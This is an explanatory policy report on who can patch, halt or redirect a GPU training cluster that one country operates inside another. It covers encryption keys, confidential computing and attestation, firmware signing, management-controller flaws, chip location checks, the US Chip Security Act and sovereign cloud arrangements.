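Suppose T keeps the key for its disks in its own key manager. Six weeks into the training run, its government orders T to stop, and T sets the key manager to refuse all requests. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* describes the same situation on AWS, where each machine receives the data key when it attaches its disk, and its hardware keeps the key until the disk is detached. If the example cluster works the same way, all 2,000 servers will at first go on reading from and writing to their disks.

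The refusal takes effect the next time a machine has to attach a disk. When a server breaks down, the scheduler assigns a replacement, but the replacement can't open its disk, so the synchronised job can't restart. At Meta's failure rate, the example cluster would have about 3.6 hardware interruptions a day. If each one took a server out of service, the job would end after 24 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 6.7 hours on average. Spare servers with their disks already attached would keep the job running longer.

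Customers who want a firmer deadline can set one on Google's cloud. Google Cloud's *Protect resources with Cloud KMS keys* describes an option that shuts down a virtual machine within seven hours after the customer revokes its key. For T's job, the chance that a hardware failure would come first is

1 − e^(−7 ÷ 6.7) ≈ 65%.

The option matters more for small jobs. At the same rate, a single server would have a hardware interruption about once every 560 days, so a job on one machine could otherwise continue for a year and a half after its owner withdrew the key. Customers can reverse disabling a key, but not destroying it. Their keys also don't cover the local disks inside Google's servers, where training jobs often keep temporary copies of their data. Google's own systems manage the keys for those disks.

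Even when the refusal works, it halts only T's job. V's firm can wipe the disks and give all 2,000 servers to another customer the same day. T can't use its key to prevent this, install software or choose the next job. A government would need control of the scheduler, an administrator account or the power supply to stop the machines themselves.

T's key also doesn't protect it if V's firm switches the service off. T would lose access to the machines and may be unable to read its own checkpoints, because they have two layers of encryption. AWS states that customers cannot decrypt this data outside AWS, even with the external key. On Google's cloud, decryption requires both Google's key and the customer's. Neither side can recover the data alone, so each can deny it to the other. To continue elsewhere, T would need a second copy of its checkpoints, stored outside V's reach and encrypted without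 V's key service.

The German cybersecurity agency BSI published criteria for cloud autonomy in April 2026 that treat the two problems separately. As summarised in arc42's *C3A*, one criterion calls for external key management, or an equivalent, for infrastructure and platform services. Another requires the service to keep working when its connections outside the EU are cut. The criteria are not binding, but a customer that adopts them should ask for both, because external key management does not ensure that the service keeps working when those connections are cut.

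### Confidential computing on GPUs

External keys protect stored data, but a running job needs its data and model in readable form. Without further protection, V's staff could use root access to copy the model from memory.

Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with keys that the host's software and administrators never have. Intel and AMD offer this on their server processors. NVIDIA extended it to GPUs with the H100 generation, though the GPU's protection works only together with the processor's. V's staff could still start and stop T's virtual machine, but they should be unable to read or alter its contents.

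For *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) at IBM and Ohio State University tested how well an H100 GPU blocks access from its host machine. They used the host to read every position in the GPU's main block of control registers. In confidential mode, 99.78% of the readings were zero because the GPU hid the registers. Another 1,042 positions still returned values, and NVIDIA has not published what most of these registers do. The researchers tested only one GPU because their system did not support confidential mode across several.

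Protection depends on the GPU generation. On the H100, traffic between the processor and the GPU is encrypted, but the GPU's own memory and its direct links to other GPUs are not, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). NVIDIA added both protections in the next generation, Blackwell. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a Blackwell system that protects the model's weights on the processor, in GPU memory and on the links between them. Training on 2,000 servers also sends a lot of data over the network. Gu and colleagues note that data leaving the protected area needs separate encryption in software, which T would also have to arrange.

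None of this prevents a halt, because confidential computing does not protect availability. Gu and colleagues write that anyone who controls the host can "launch denial of service attacks at will". V's firm could switch off T's virtual machines and give the GPUs to somebody else.

### Attestation and the companies behind it

T's engineers are in another country and cannot see whether V's firm has turned these protections on. Attestation gives them signed evidence from the hardware. Gu and colleagues reconstructed the process for NVIDIA's GPUs. NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each GPU at the factory and issues a certificate for it. When T's virtual machine starts, a program called a verifier fetches this certificate and follows a chain of signatures up to its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate. It also checks with an NVIDIA service whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked.

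The GPU sends a signed report with 64 measurement records, each containing a cryptographic fingerprint of a component such as a piece of firmware or a setting. The verifier compares these fingerprints with reference values that NVIDIA publishes for that version of the firmware and driver. If they match, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state. The CPU needs a similar check, with certificates from its own manufacturer.

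T can make the release of its encryption keys depend on the result. NVIDIA describes a setup in which a verifier releases secrets to a workload only if the evidence satisfies the owner's policy. This gives T a limited veto over patches. If V's firm installed GPU firmware that T had not approved, the fingerprints would no longer match T's policy, and T's verifier would withhold the keys. T could refuse to run on the new version but could not install a different one, and V's firm could end the service in response.

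The check involves several companies:

| Function | Who performs it | What follows from a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Certifying the GPU | NVIDIA | A GPU with a revoked certificate fails the check |
| Publishing reference values for firmware and drivers | NVIDIA | A version without valid reference values fails the check |
| Reporting whether certificates are still valid | NVIDIA | A verifier that insists on a current answer cannot finish |
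| Certifying the processor | Intel or AMD | The virtual machine cannot prove that it is protected |
| Comparing the evidence with the reference values | NVIDIA, another verification service or the tenant | The tenant can use a different verifier |

Tenants have a real choice only over the last function. NVIDIA runs a cloud verification service that issues signed tokens with the results, and it labels this route "Most Secure" in *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*. Intel's rival service, Intel Trust Authority, can check NVIDIA GPUs with a locally installed verifier. T could use this verifier to avoid sending its evidence to NVIDIA, but Intel acknowledges that the verifier still depends on NVIDIA for reference values and certificate status.

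Revoking a certificate does not switch off a GPU. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* only recommends that the user stop using the device or software and obtain a replacement. A customer who never asks for attestation might not notice the revocation. T would notice immediately if its keys depended on attestation, because its jobs would no longer start. The more T relies on attestation for protection against V's firm, the more it depends on NVIDIA and on Intel or AMD, all American companies.

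### What attestation proves to a distant party

A successful check is good evidence that T is dealing with a genuine NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode, with firmware that NVIDIA recognises. The processor's report also shows what software the virtual machine started with. Neither identifies the cluster's administrators or guarantees that the machine will remain available. Both cover only the machines T checks, so V's firm could run anything on the others.

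Attestation doesn't show where the machine is, either. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn et al., 2025) explains that location matters because Intel and AMD design their protections to withstand a hostile administrator and some physical attacks, such as reading removed memory chips, but explicitly exclude active tampering with a running machine. Confidential computing therefore protects T better against V's remote staff than against the owner in H, whose employees can open the servers.

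Rezabek and colleagues propose adding evidence from the data centre to the processor's attestation. A security chip in the server holds a certificate from the cloud provider, and software ties this certificate to the attestation, so a distant customer can confirm that its virtual machine is running on that provider's hardware. They built a prototype on Google's cloud. They assume that a provider would lose more in reputation and revenue than it could gain by tampering with its own machines. This assumption is reasonable for a large cloud company acting freely, but less so if the host state can order a site operator to cooperate.

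*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a method intended to avoid relying on any company's certificate. It recognises an individual GPU by small timing differences and adds evidence of the GPU's location on the network. The method works on consumer cards that lack confidential computing, so it complements NVIDIA's attestation more than it replaces it.

In October, The Hacker News (2025) described TEE.Fail, a physical attack in which researchers inspected the memory traffic of running servers and extracted attestation keys, some from fully updated machines. With these keys, an attacker could make an unprotected machine appear protected. The researchers showed that the attack also undermined NVIDIA's confidential computing, because the GPU relies on the processor. Rezabek and colleagues put the cost of such attacks at under $1,000. The attacker needs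 physical access to the server, so in the example the risk comes from the owner in H or an intruder, not from V's remote staff.

Remote staff may have other methods on older hardware. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan, the first processors with the current version of AMD's protection. The attack extracts the secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys, so a machine with old, vulnerable firmware could report that its firmware was up to date. Gu and colleagues found less serious flaws in the H100's link to its processor and reported them to NVIDIA. Some information about commands was unencrypted, and a hostile host could change the order of commands. A tenant therefore needs to know which generation of processor and GPU it is renting before it relies on attestation.

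When an attestation key leaks, the manufacturer usually revokes its certificate. A tenant that ignored revocations to avoid depending on NVIDIA, Intel or AMD would also accept evidence signed with leaked keys.

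## Firmware, updates and controls built into chips

An attestation report shows which firmware a GPU is running. To change that firmware, the vendor (NVIDIA in the example) normally has to sign the new version and the administrators (V's firm) have to install it. Some products are exceptions because the vendor can update them without the administrators, and one of these caused a worldwide outage in 2024.

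### The management controller

Nearly every data centre server contains a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer with its own processor, operating system and, usually, network port. It runs on standby power, so it works whenever the server is plugged in, even if the main processors are off or the server's operating system has crashed. Operators normally connect BMCs to a separate management network that tenants cannot reach.

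Suppose one of the 2,000 servers stops responding. An engineer at V's firm logs in to the server's management controller from abroad, reads the temperatures and error log, and switches the server off and on again. If that doesn't help, she can attach a disk image over the network, start the server from it and install a new operating system. She can also update the firmware of other components. Most controllers accept commands through an industry standard called Redfish, so a script can send the same command to all 2,000 servers.

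Her access therefore lets her halt a server by switching it off, patch it, or redirect it by reinstalling it as part of another cluster. She could not read disks encrypted with T's key, but T would still lose the machine. Root access would not protect T, because the controller works underneath the operating system. Slurm and Kubernetes would show only that a server had disappeared, while the controller's own log would record who gave the order.

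If V's firm abandoned the cluster, anyone in H with the controller passwords could rebuild every server from scratch. Without the passwords, H's engineers would be slower, because they would have to reset each server's controller on site, which many server makers provide a way to do.

### From the vendor's build to a restart

Suppose NVIDIA discovers a flaw in its GPU firmware. The correction reaches the example cluster in five steps:

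1. NVIDIA's engineers correct the source code and build a new firmware file.
2. A signing service computes a fingerprint of the file and signs it with NVIDIA's secret key. Vendors commonly keep such keys in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that can sign a file without releasing the key.
3. NVIDIA sends the signed file to server makers and customers. A server maker may test it and bundle it with other firmware before passing it on.
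4. An administrator at V's firm sends the file to each management controller, which passes it to the GPU board. The hardware checks the signature and rejects the file if it is not valid.
5. The administrator restarts the server, often by cutting its power completely, and the new firmware takes effect.

The check in the fourth step depends on keys that NVIDIA puts into the GPU at the factory. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes how the H100 uses them to verify its firmware each time the chip starts. V's firm cannot replace these keys, so it cannot make the GPU accept firmware of its own.

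The restart gives V's firm a lot of control over timing. T's job uses every server, so the firm can stop the job, wait up to two months for it to finish, or update each server when it breaks down. Published failure rates imply between 4.6 and 9.8 interruptions a day on a cluster of this size, so the last method would take at least 204 days at the highest rate (2,000 ÷ 9.8) and 435 days at the lowest. In practice the firm must either interrupt T's job or leave the flaw in place, and NVIDIA has no say in the choice.

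### Signing and installing

The division between signing and installing differs from one component to another:

| Component | Who supplies new versions | Who can install them |
|---|---|---|
| Management controller firmware | The server maker, often using code from a specialist supplier | Administrators of the management controller |
| GPU firmware | NVIDIA | Administrators of the management controller or, for the part that loads with the driver, of the operating system |
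| GPU driver | NVIDIA, though operators can modify the open-source part | Administrators of the operating system |
| Network processor firmware | The processor's maker | Administrators of the network processor or of the server, depending on its settings |

The driver is the program through which the operating system uses the GPU. In 2022 NVIDIA began publishing the source code of the part of its Linux driver that runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. An operator can repair or change that part without NVIDIA's help. But the driver also loads firmware into a small processor on the GPU that does much of the management work, and this firmware needs NVIDIA's signature. An independent repair team in H could therefore fix some driver faults but not others.

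Network processors can limit even a customer who rents whole servers. A card such as NVIDIA's BlueField connects a server to the network and runs its own operating system. The operator can configure the card so that the server's administrators cannot change it. T might then have root access to all 2,000 servers while V's firm still controlled which networks and storage they could reach.

A vendor that can only sign firmware cannot force a cluster to run it. If NVIDIA signed a version that halved the GPUs' speed, the GPUs in H would not slow down until an administrator installed it. NVIDIA could also refuse to sign any more updates for the cluster, but the GPUs would keep running their current firmware. The lack of updates would do more harm over time, as researchers found new flaws and new software stopped supporting the old firmware. The need for an administrator to install updates gives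 less protection if V is the United States, because one government could then give orders to both NVIDIA and the administrator.

A firmware update can be irreversible if the chip blocks older versions. Each version carries a security number, and the chip stores the lowest number it will accept, in some designs by burning tiny fuses. Without this block, someone with installation rights could reinstall an old version with a valid signature and a known flaw. But if V's firm installed a version that removed a function T needed, a later operator in H could not reinstall the earlier one, even with every password. The operator would need NVIDIA to sign a new version that restored the function.

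### Licences that expire

Some software stops or slows down unless it can regularly obtain a licence. NVIDIA's vGPU software, which divides a physical GPU among several virtual machines, already works this way. Each virtual machine borrows a licence from a server. A virtual machine without a licence starts at full speed, but the software reduces its performance after 20 minutes and again after 24 hours, without anyone installing anything or sending a command.

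The licence server can run in NVIDIA's cloud or at the customer's site. A local server keeps issuing licences when the international link fails, until the subscription expires. If V's firm bought the subscription, H would still depend on the firm or NVIDIA to renew it.

This would not stop T's training run, because NVIDIA's ordinary data centre driver works on whole GPUs without a licence server. It would matter more on a cluster that rents out fractions of GPUs. A new operator would also have to check the licences for the cluster's other software, such as storage and monitoring programs, since one expired licence for a program that every job needs could halt every job.

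### Flaws in management controllers

In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, software from the American company AMI that several server makers use in their management controllers. The flaw, CVE-2024-54085, received the maximum severity score of 10. It let anyone who could reach a controller over the network gain administrator access without a valid login. Eclypsium said an intruder could control the server remotely, install malicious software or firmware, damage components, or restart the machine endlessly.

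One of the affected models was HPE's Cray XD670, which holds eight NVIDIA GPUs. On a cluster of these servers, an intruder on the management network would have had the same powers as the engineer at V's firm. A separate management network reduces this risk, but access to its gateway can then give an intruder as much control as 2,000 passwords would.

AMI released its fix in March but could not install it on anyone's server. Server makers had to build it into their own firmware, and operators then had to install it. In June the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. It was the first management controller flaw on the list.

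In September 2025, the security company Binarly disclosed flaws in how some Supermicro management controllers checked firmware signatures. Whereas the AMI flaw let outsiders install firmware, these flaws let someone who already had administrator access install firmware that Supermicro had never signed. That firmware could survive a reinstallation of the operating system. One of the flaws bypassed a fix that Supermicro had issued in January. A former operator could have used these flaws, while it still had administrator access, to leave its own firmware on the machines.

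### What one automatic update can halt

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Falcon software on Windows computers. Falcon ran in the Windows kernel, so the error crashed the whole computer, and many crashed again each time they restarted. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals, banks and broadcasters lost systems.

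CrowdStrike both wrote and installed this kind of update. Many customers had chosen to run an older version of Falcon so that others would run into any faults first. But that setting covered only the program itself. CrowdStrike sent the faulty file, which contained new detection rules, to everyone at once and withdrew it after 78 minutes. The update had affected about 109,000 machines a minute on average. At that rate, it would reach 2,000 servers in just over a second.

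Withdrawing the file did not repair machines that could no longer start. In many cases someone had to start the computer in a special mode and delete the file by hand, and on encrypted computers they first needed a recovery key. CrowdStrike reported ten days later that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online. If each server in the example cluster needed 15 minutes of work, repairing all 2,000 would take 500 hours of labour. V's firm could do some of this work through the management controllers, but if the update had damaged the controllers, only people in H could make the repairs.

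Afterwards, CrowdStrike began releasing detection rules in stages, gave customers control over when they receive them, and added checks for the error that caused the crash. Since April 2025 Microsoft has required companies in its security software programme to release updates gradually. It has also built a way to repair Windows machines that cannot start, and has been working with security companies to move their products out of the kernel.

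The outage is an imperfect guide to GPU clusters because most run Linux, where the update did not affect Falcon, and operators usually choose when to install GPU drivers and firmware. But it shows how much can stop when a vendor can update software that has privileged access to the machines it runs on. An operator can check whether its own cluster is exposed by listing every program that runs with root access and updates itself.

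### What NVIDIA's fleet software reports

A GPU can show roughly where it is without special hardware. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the GPU a random number, which the GPU signs with a secret key and sends back. Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the signal has to travel both ways, so the GPU is at most 150 kilometres away for each millisecond the reply takes. A reply within 4 milliseconds would place it within 600 kilometres of the server.

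A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the GPU seem further away, but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. A fast reply can therefore confirm that a GPU is near a landmark, but a slow one might mean that the GPU was smuggled or that the network is congested. The method also assumes that nobody has copied the secret key, because an accomplice near the landmark could use a copy to answer for a GPU on another continent.

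In December 2025, NVIDIA announced monitoring software for GPU fleets. According to Reuters, its location feature estimates a GPU's location from the delay in communication with NVIDIA's servers. Tom's Hardware reported at the time that NVIDIA had demonstrated the feature privately but had not formally confirmed that the software could locate its hardware. Wccftech, citing a company statement, reported that the software shows the country in which a GPU is operating.

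NVIDIA has now made the software, Fleet Intelligence, generally available. A program on each server sends data about the GPUs and processors to NVIDIA's cloud service, which lists the machines, reports faults and uses attestation to check the integrity of the GPUs. NVIDIA says that the service is opt-in, that customers install it themselves and that the program on the server is open source.

The service does not provide the power to patch, halt or redirect a cluster. According to Converge Digest, it only reads data, cannot change a GPU's settings, and contains no tracking hardware, kill switch (a function for disabling a device remotely) or backdoor (a hidden way in). A report in Vietnam Star quotes NVIDIA's statement to CNBC that neither the company nor outsiders can use the software to disable chips.

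Because the program is open source, customers can check what it sends and does, and that is better evidence than the company's assurance. In the example, V's firm would decide whether to install it. If it did, NVIDIA would learn the condition and probable country of a cluster in H. The owner and T would learn this only if V's firm shared the results. If the firm removed the program, the reports would stop but the GPUs would keep working.

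### China's questions about the H20

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA over alleged security risks in the H20, a less powerful GPU that the company designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking functions in exported chips, and American experts who had reportedly said that NVIDIA's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature. It told NVIDIA to explain the risks and provide documents, but published no technical evidence.

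NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, published an article that said its chips had no kill switches either and should not have them. He wrote that a built-in switch would be a permanent flaw beyond the owner's control and an invitation to hackers. He argued that features for locating or wiping a lost phone were not a precedent, because the phone's owner chooses to turn those features on.

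Outsiders can't fully confirm such a denial, because customers can't read the source code of most GPU firmware, and failing to find a hidden function doesn't prove that there is none. But a secret switch would need a signal to trigger it, and an operator can watch or block the traffic between a GPU server and the outside world. NVIDIA's known powers are easier to assess. It can sign a harmful update, but a Chinese operator that installs firmware updates itself can decline it.

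### The Chip Security Act

The US Chip Security Act, the bill that worried Beijing, was introduced in May 2025. A House committee approved it 42 to 0 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025), and its supporters then attached it to the annual defence bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December 2026. The House's final version includes the Act among three export control measures, which The Business Times expected Congress to pass within days (*New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). The House could vote that week (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). As of 9 December 2026, the Act was not law.

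Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, set out a detailed version in June. Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, offered it as an addition to the House's defence bill. It would give the Department of Commerce a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to show whether a chip had been illegally diverted to a country such as China. Commerce could accept any of these methods:

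- periodic inspections or inventories at the approved site
- periodic statements from an American company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that every chip is accounted for
- location checks with a landmark server, using secure software or firmware
- any other method that gives Commerce enough confidence

For foreign-operated clusters, the second method may matter most. Commerce could accept an American company's statements only if the company certified that it continuously controlled the chips' operation, repair and disposal. If V were the United States, V's firm could meet this requirement with its existing administrator accounts and records. A local operator in H would have to be recognized as reliable or accept inspections or location checks. The proposal would therefore give the owner in H a reason to keep an American operator.

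Huizenga's text also says that it doesn't direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware, or anything that may hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing restricts a device to certain places). These clauses don't forbid kill switches, and another clause preserves the department's existing powers. Commerce would also have to study improvements within two years, and could require them up to two years after that.

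Accounts differ on whether companies can carry out the location checks. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's representatives told Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, that they could do the tracking. Foster said they never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. NVIDIA's own fleet software makes Foster's account plausible, at least for customers who cooperate.

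Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a smuggler with advance notice could arrange the site before the inspectors arrived. Rehman acknowledges having no legal training, but the wording of Huizenga's text supports the point. Commerce could address this by requiring in its regulations that inspections come at short notice.

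All four methods detect diversion, but none of them stops a chip from running. They would also miss a customer in China who rented GPUs in H over the internet, because the GPUs would be where they should be. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, told Reuters that a separate part of the defence bill would require a licence for remote access to AI chips.

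### Proposals to stop chips remotely

Ansari's taxonomy covers 20 ways to govern AI through its hardware. It rates each on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means that working systems or prototypes exist, and "near-term" that only engineering remains. "Requires R&D" describes a plausible idea with no working prototype, and "speculative" a concept with no clear way to build it. These are the ratings that bear most closely on who can halt a cluster:

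| Mechanism | Rating in April 2026 | Effect on the example cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider suspends a customer | Currently deployable | V's firm can already do this to T |
| Location checks using signal delay | Near-term | The party running the checks learns roughly where the GPUs are |
| Location checks in tamper-resistant hardware | Requires R&D | The same, with stronger protection against deception |
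| Licences that an authority must renew | Near-term on existing security features; requires R&D to resist a hostile state | The authority can slow or stop the GPUs by not renewing |
| Off-switches built into the chip | Requires R&D | The same, and harder to remove |
| Remote slowdown or disabling | Requires R&D technically; speculative politically | Depends on who holds the authority |
| Joint approval of training runs by several parties | Speculative | No run starts until the required parties sign |

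The ratings come from a review of published work, not from hardware tests. Where sources disagreed, Ansari used the more cautious one. NVIDIA's fleet software suggests that location checks using signal delay are closer to general use than "near-term" implies. However, a customer who installs the software voluntarily isn't trying to deceive it the way a smuggler would.

The most detailed off-switch design in the review, by Petrie, would place thousands of small security blocks across a chip. Each block would control circuitry the chip needs and hold an allowance that computation uses up and a signed licence refills. If the allowance ran out, the block would stop its circuitry and the chip would no longer work properly. No prototype exists. With 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each, the design would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

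An alternative called offline licensing, described in RAND research, would cut a GPU's performance to 1% of normal when its licence expired. The example cluster's 16,000 GPUs would then do the work of 160. Ansari compares this to Intel On Demand, which lets customers pay to activate extra features in a processor they already have.

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the newest of these controls, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to reach data centres, for a total of five and a half to eight years. A software update could add location checks to the H100s in the example cluster, but not Petrie's blocks.

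At present, a GPU keeps running its current firmware if NVIDIA sends nothing, but a GPU that needs licences would eventually stop without new ones. If H cut the international link to keep V's firm out, it would therefore need a stock of licences or an issuer at home to keep the cluster running.

### The dispute over built-in controls

Supporters of built-in controls point to a weakness in export rules. Ansari notes that the rules alone give officials no way to verify where a chip goes or who uses it once it has left the United States. The Business Times reports that US prosecutors are examining whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based NVIDIA customer, helped smuggle NVIDIA products to China, which Megaspeed denies. Location checks could alert officials to missing chips much sooner than such an investigation.

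According to the original US Senate bill, chip security mechanisms would make export controls more flexible and allow larger shipments to more partner countries. On this view, a state such as H would accept some monitoring in return for chips that the US might otherwise not let it buy. An international agreement to limit AI training would need similar monitoring, because each side would want evidence that the other was complying.

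Remote disabling goes further than detection, since it would also make a smuggled chip useless. Reber objects that any such control gives attackers a single target, and the AMI flaw supports him. AMI intended its controllers to accept commands only from administrators, but a mistake in shared software exposed servers from several makers at once. An off-switch in every AI chip would be a far more valuable target than those controllers.

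Two proposed measures partly answer this objection: Petrie's design uses thousands of separate blocks, which would make the switch difficult to remove physically, and a related proposal recommends open-source designs that outsiders can examine. But every block would accept the same authority's licences, so these measures would not protect the authority's own systems. An attacker who stole the authority's signing key could issue licences for smuggled chips, and one who blocked it from issuing licences could stop chips everywhere once their allowances ran out. Petrie's design also permanently fixes the matching public keys in the chip, so a stolen key would be hard to replace unless the designers had included spares.

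Longer licences would better protect legitimate users against such an attack, but they would also help smugglers. With 30-day licences, T's training run could survive an outage of up to 30 days, and so could a stolen cluster. Two-month licences would let T finish its run without a renewal, but would also give a smuggler time to train a model of the same size.

The political objection to remote disabling is that it concentrates power. Ansari calls this the main obstacle, ahead of any technical one, because many states would not accept a switch that gave another country such leverage. China summoned NVIDIA over a switch that nobody had shown to exist. In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that Beijing had also called the three chip measures a threat to supply chains when Congress moved to put them in the defence bill.

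A foreign operator arguably has most of this power already. V's firm can stop T's job today, so an off-switch would add little. It would matter much more if H took over the cluster. H could replace V's firm, reset the management controllers and install its own scheduler, but the chips would still stop when their licences expired. The same switch could also stop V's firm if the firm defied the authority. Built-in controls would therefore weaken the protection that a state gains by operating its own cluster, so states that have invested in doing so have the most reason to oppose them.

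Another proposal is to require several governments to agree before anyone can disable a chip, so that no state could act alone. Ansari found no detailed design for this. The rule would also have to cover disagreements, since a single government's refusal could stop the chips if each renewal required agreement, or protect a smuggler if each shutdown did.

Physical inspection avoids most of these problems and is possible now. An inspector can count GPUs without being able to switch them off, and the host state can see who enters the building. But inspections take a lot of labour and don't provide continuous monitoring. Ansari argues that hardware controls should aim, like nuclear inspections, to make tampering evident, since no chip can withstand every attack by a state that possesses it. Location checks combined with short-notice inspections could approach that standard without giving anyone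 a new power to halt a cluster.

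## Who holds each power in cloud, colocation and locally operated clusters

As with firmware, a company writes each new version of cloud software and administrators install it. The contracts behind the cluster determine who employs those administrators. The same 2,000 servers in the same hall in H could operate under any of six common arrangements, and different people would hold the powers to patch, halt and redirect them under each.

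In the first five arrangements in the table, V's firm is a cloud company that supplies the software, the machines or both. In the sixth, colocation, T brings its own machines and rents only space, power and cooling. The table omits powers that are the same in every arrangement: NVIDIA writes and signs the GPU firmware, T can stop its own jobs, and the government of H can order the electricity company to cut the supply.

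| Arrangement | Patch | Halt | Redirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary region of a foreign cloud | V's firm writes and installs | V's firm, remotely or on site | V's firm |
| Separate regional cloud that V's firm owns | V's firm writes; its subsidiary's local staff install | The subsidiary's local staff | The subsidiary's local staff |
| V's software run by a company from H | V's firm writes; the company from H installs | The company from H | The company from H |
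| V's managed equipment in a customer's building | V's firm writes and installs | V's firm remotely; the building's owner by cutting the power | V's firm |
| Rented bare-metal servers | T installs the operating system and scheduler; V's firm installs management controller firmware | T through its software; V's firm through the management controllers; the building's owner by cutting the power | T chooses the jobs; V's firm can take back whole servers |
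| Colocation | T installs everything | T through its software; the building's owner by cutting the power | T |

The example cluster has so far been closest to the fourth row, except that the owner in H also owns the machines.

### An ordinary region of a foreign cloud

A cloud region is a group of data centres that a provider runs in one area and sells as a single location. Choosing a region in H puts T's data and machines in H but changes little else. In *What cloud sovereignty really means*, a comparison of European cloud services for the Uptime Institute, Rogers (2026) notes that the provider still uses a global control plane in an ordinary region, and that its staff may handle operations and support from other countries.

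AWS's *Frequently Asked Questions* about its European cloud describes the usual division of work, in which AWS controls everything from the host's operating system down to the security of the building, and customers look after their own applications. T would have a root user, but only for its own cloud account. V's staff would keep root access to the physical servers. T could update the software inside its virtual machines, but not the software underneath them.

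AWS builds its regions to work independently, so that a fault in one does not spread. AWS's *Design approach* lists a few exceptions, including billing and account management. Because of these exceptions, T could lose its machines in H if somebody abroad suspended its account, even though the region itself might keep running through a failure abroad.

V's staff could stop T's virtual machines and give the servers to another customer without reading any of T's content. Providers' promises about staff access do not address this. For example, according to AWS's *European Digital Sovereignty FAQs*, the company forbids its staff to access customer content remotely unless the customer asks, the law requires it, or AWS needs to prevent fraud or abuse.

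H has less influence here than under any other arrangement. The technicians who could cut the power work for V's firm. Unless that firm leases its building from a local landlord, no company from H can halt the cluster, and H's government would have to act through the electricity supply or send officers to the site.

### AWS's separate European cloud

AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud in the German state of Brandenburg in January 2026. InfoQ's *AWS Launches European Sovereign Cloud amid Questions about U.S. Legal Jurisdiction* (2026) puts the investment at €7.8 billion. The cloud has its own login, billing and account systems and its own root certificate authority. Ordinary AWS accounts do not work there. It opened with 90 of AWS's 240 services, according to heise online's *Amazon's EU Cloud*.

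A German parent company owns three subsidiaries. One employs the staff, another owns and operates the machines, and the third holds the certificates. In the contract addendum for this cloud, AWS (2025) guarantees that everyone who operates its services and computers will work for an AWS company registered in the EU, be an EU resident or citizen, and be in the EU while doing the job. If V's firm ran the example cluster this way, an engineer at its headquarters could not cancel T's job or lower its quota and would have to ask a colleague in H.

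InfoQ quotes a Hacker News comment in which an AWS engineer in the United States says this separation exists in practice. The engineer helps develop a service that runs in the European cloud but can't see what happens there, and has to fix problems by passing messages to a colleague in Europe. Repairs that would normally take a day or two can take a month.

Such a delay could leave a large GPU cluster short of servers. Suppose a bug stopped the control plane from replacing broken servers. At Meta's failure rate, the example cluster has about 3.6 hardware interruptions a day. If each one took a server out of service, the cluster would lose about 7 servers if the bug took two days to fix, and 108, or 5.4% of the cluster, if it took 30. The 30-day figure is one engineer's estimate, and AWS would presumably treat a fault this serious as urgent. But the delay results from the design, because AWS's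 global teams still write the software and the people who can see it running are in the EU.

AWS has prepared for the loss of those global teams. In exceptional cases, authorised EU staff can independently use a replica, according to Amazon's *AWS launches AWS European Sovereign Cloud and announces expansion across Europe*. PPC Land's *AWS launches European Sovereign Cloud to address data sovereignty concerns* explains that this is a copy of the source code needed for maintenance. The staff could therefore write their own fixes in an emergency, which few local operators of foreign software can do. How well the staff could do this would depend on how many of them knew each service's code.

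### Whether Amazon could still order a shutdown

Amazon says there is "zero operational control outside of EU borders". The contract and the American engineer's description both support this claim as far as it concerns who has the administrator accounts. But Amazon.com Inc. owns the whole structure, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *AWS launches European Sovereign Cloud* praises the service but describes it as under Amazon's overall control in the United States.

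InfoQ reports that Sebastian Vogelsang asked AWS what would prevent the infrastructure from being disabled if AWS's headquarters or the US government ordered it, and that AWS had not answered. AWS's documents suggest three ways the infrastructure could be disabled, each with different obstacles.

The most direct way to halt the machines would be for someone in the United States to log in and switch them off. The separate accounts and certificates are meant to prevent this. Someone in the online discussion suggested that AWS could temporarily send American employees to Europe to do the work. AWS would break its own guarantee unless those employees joined an EU-registered AWS company and became EU residents.

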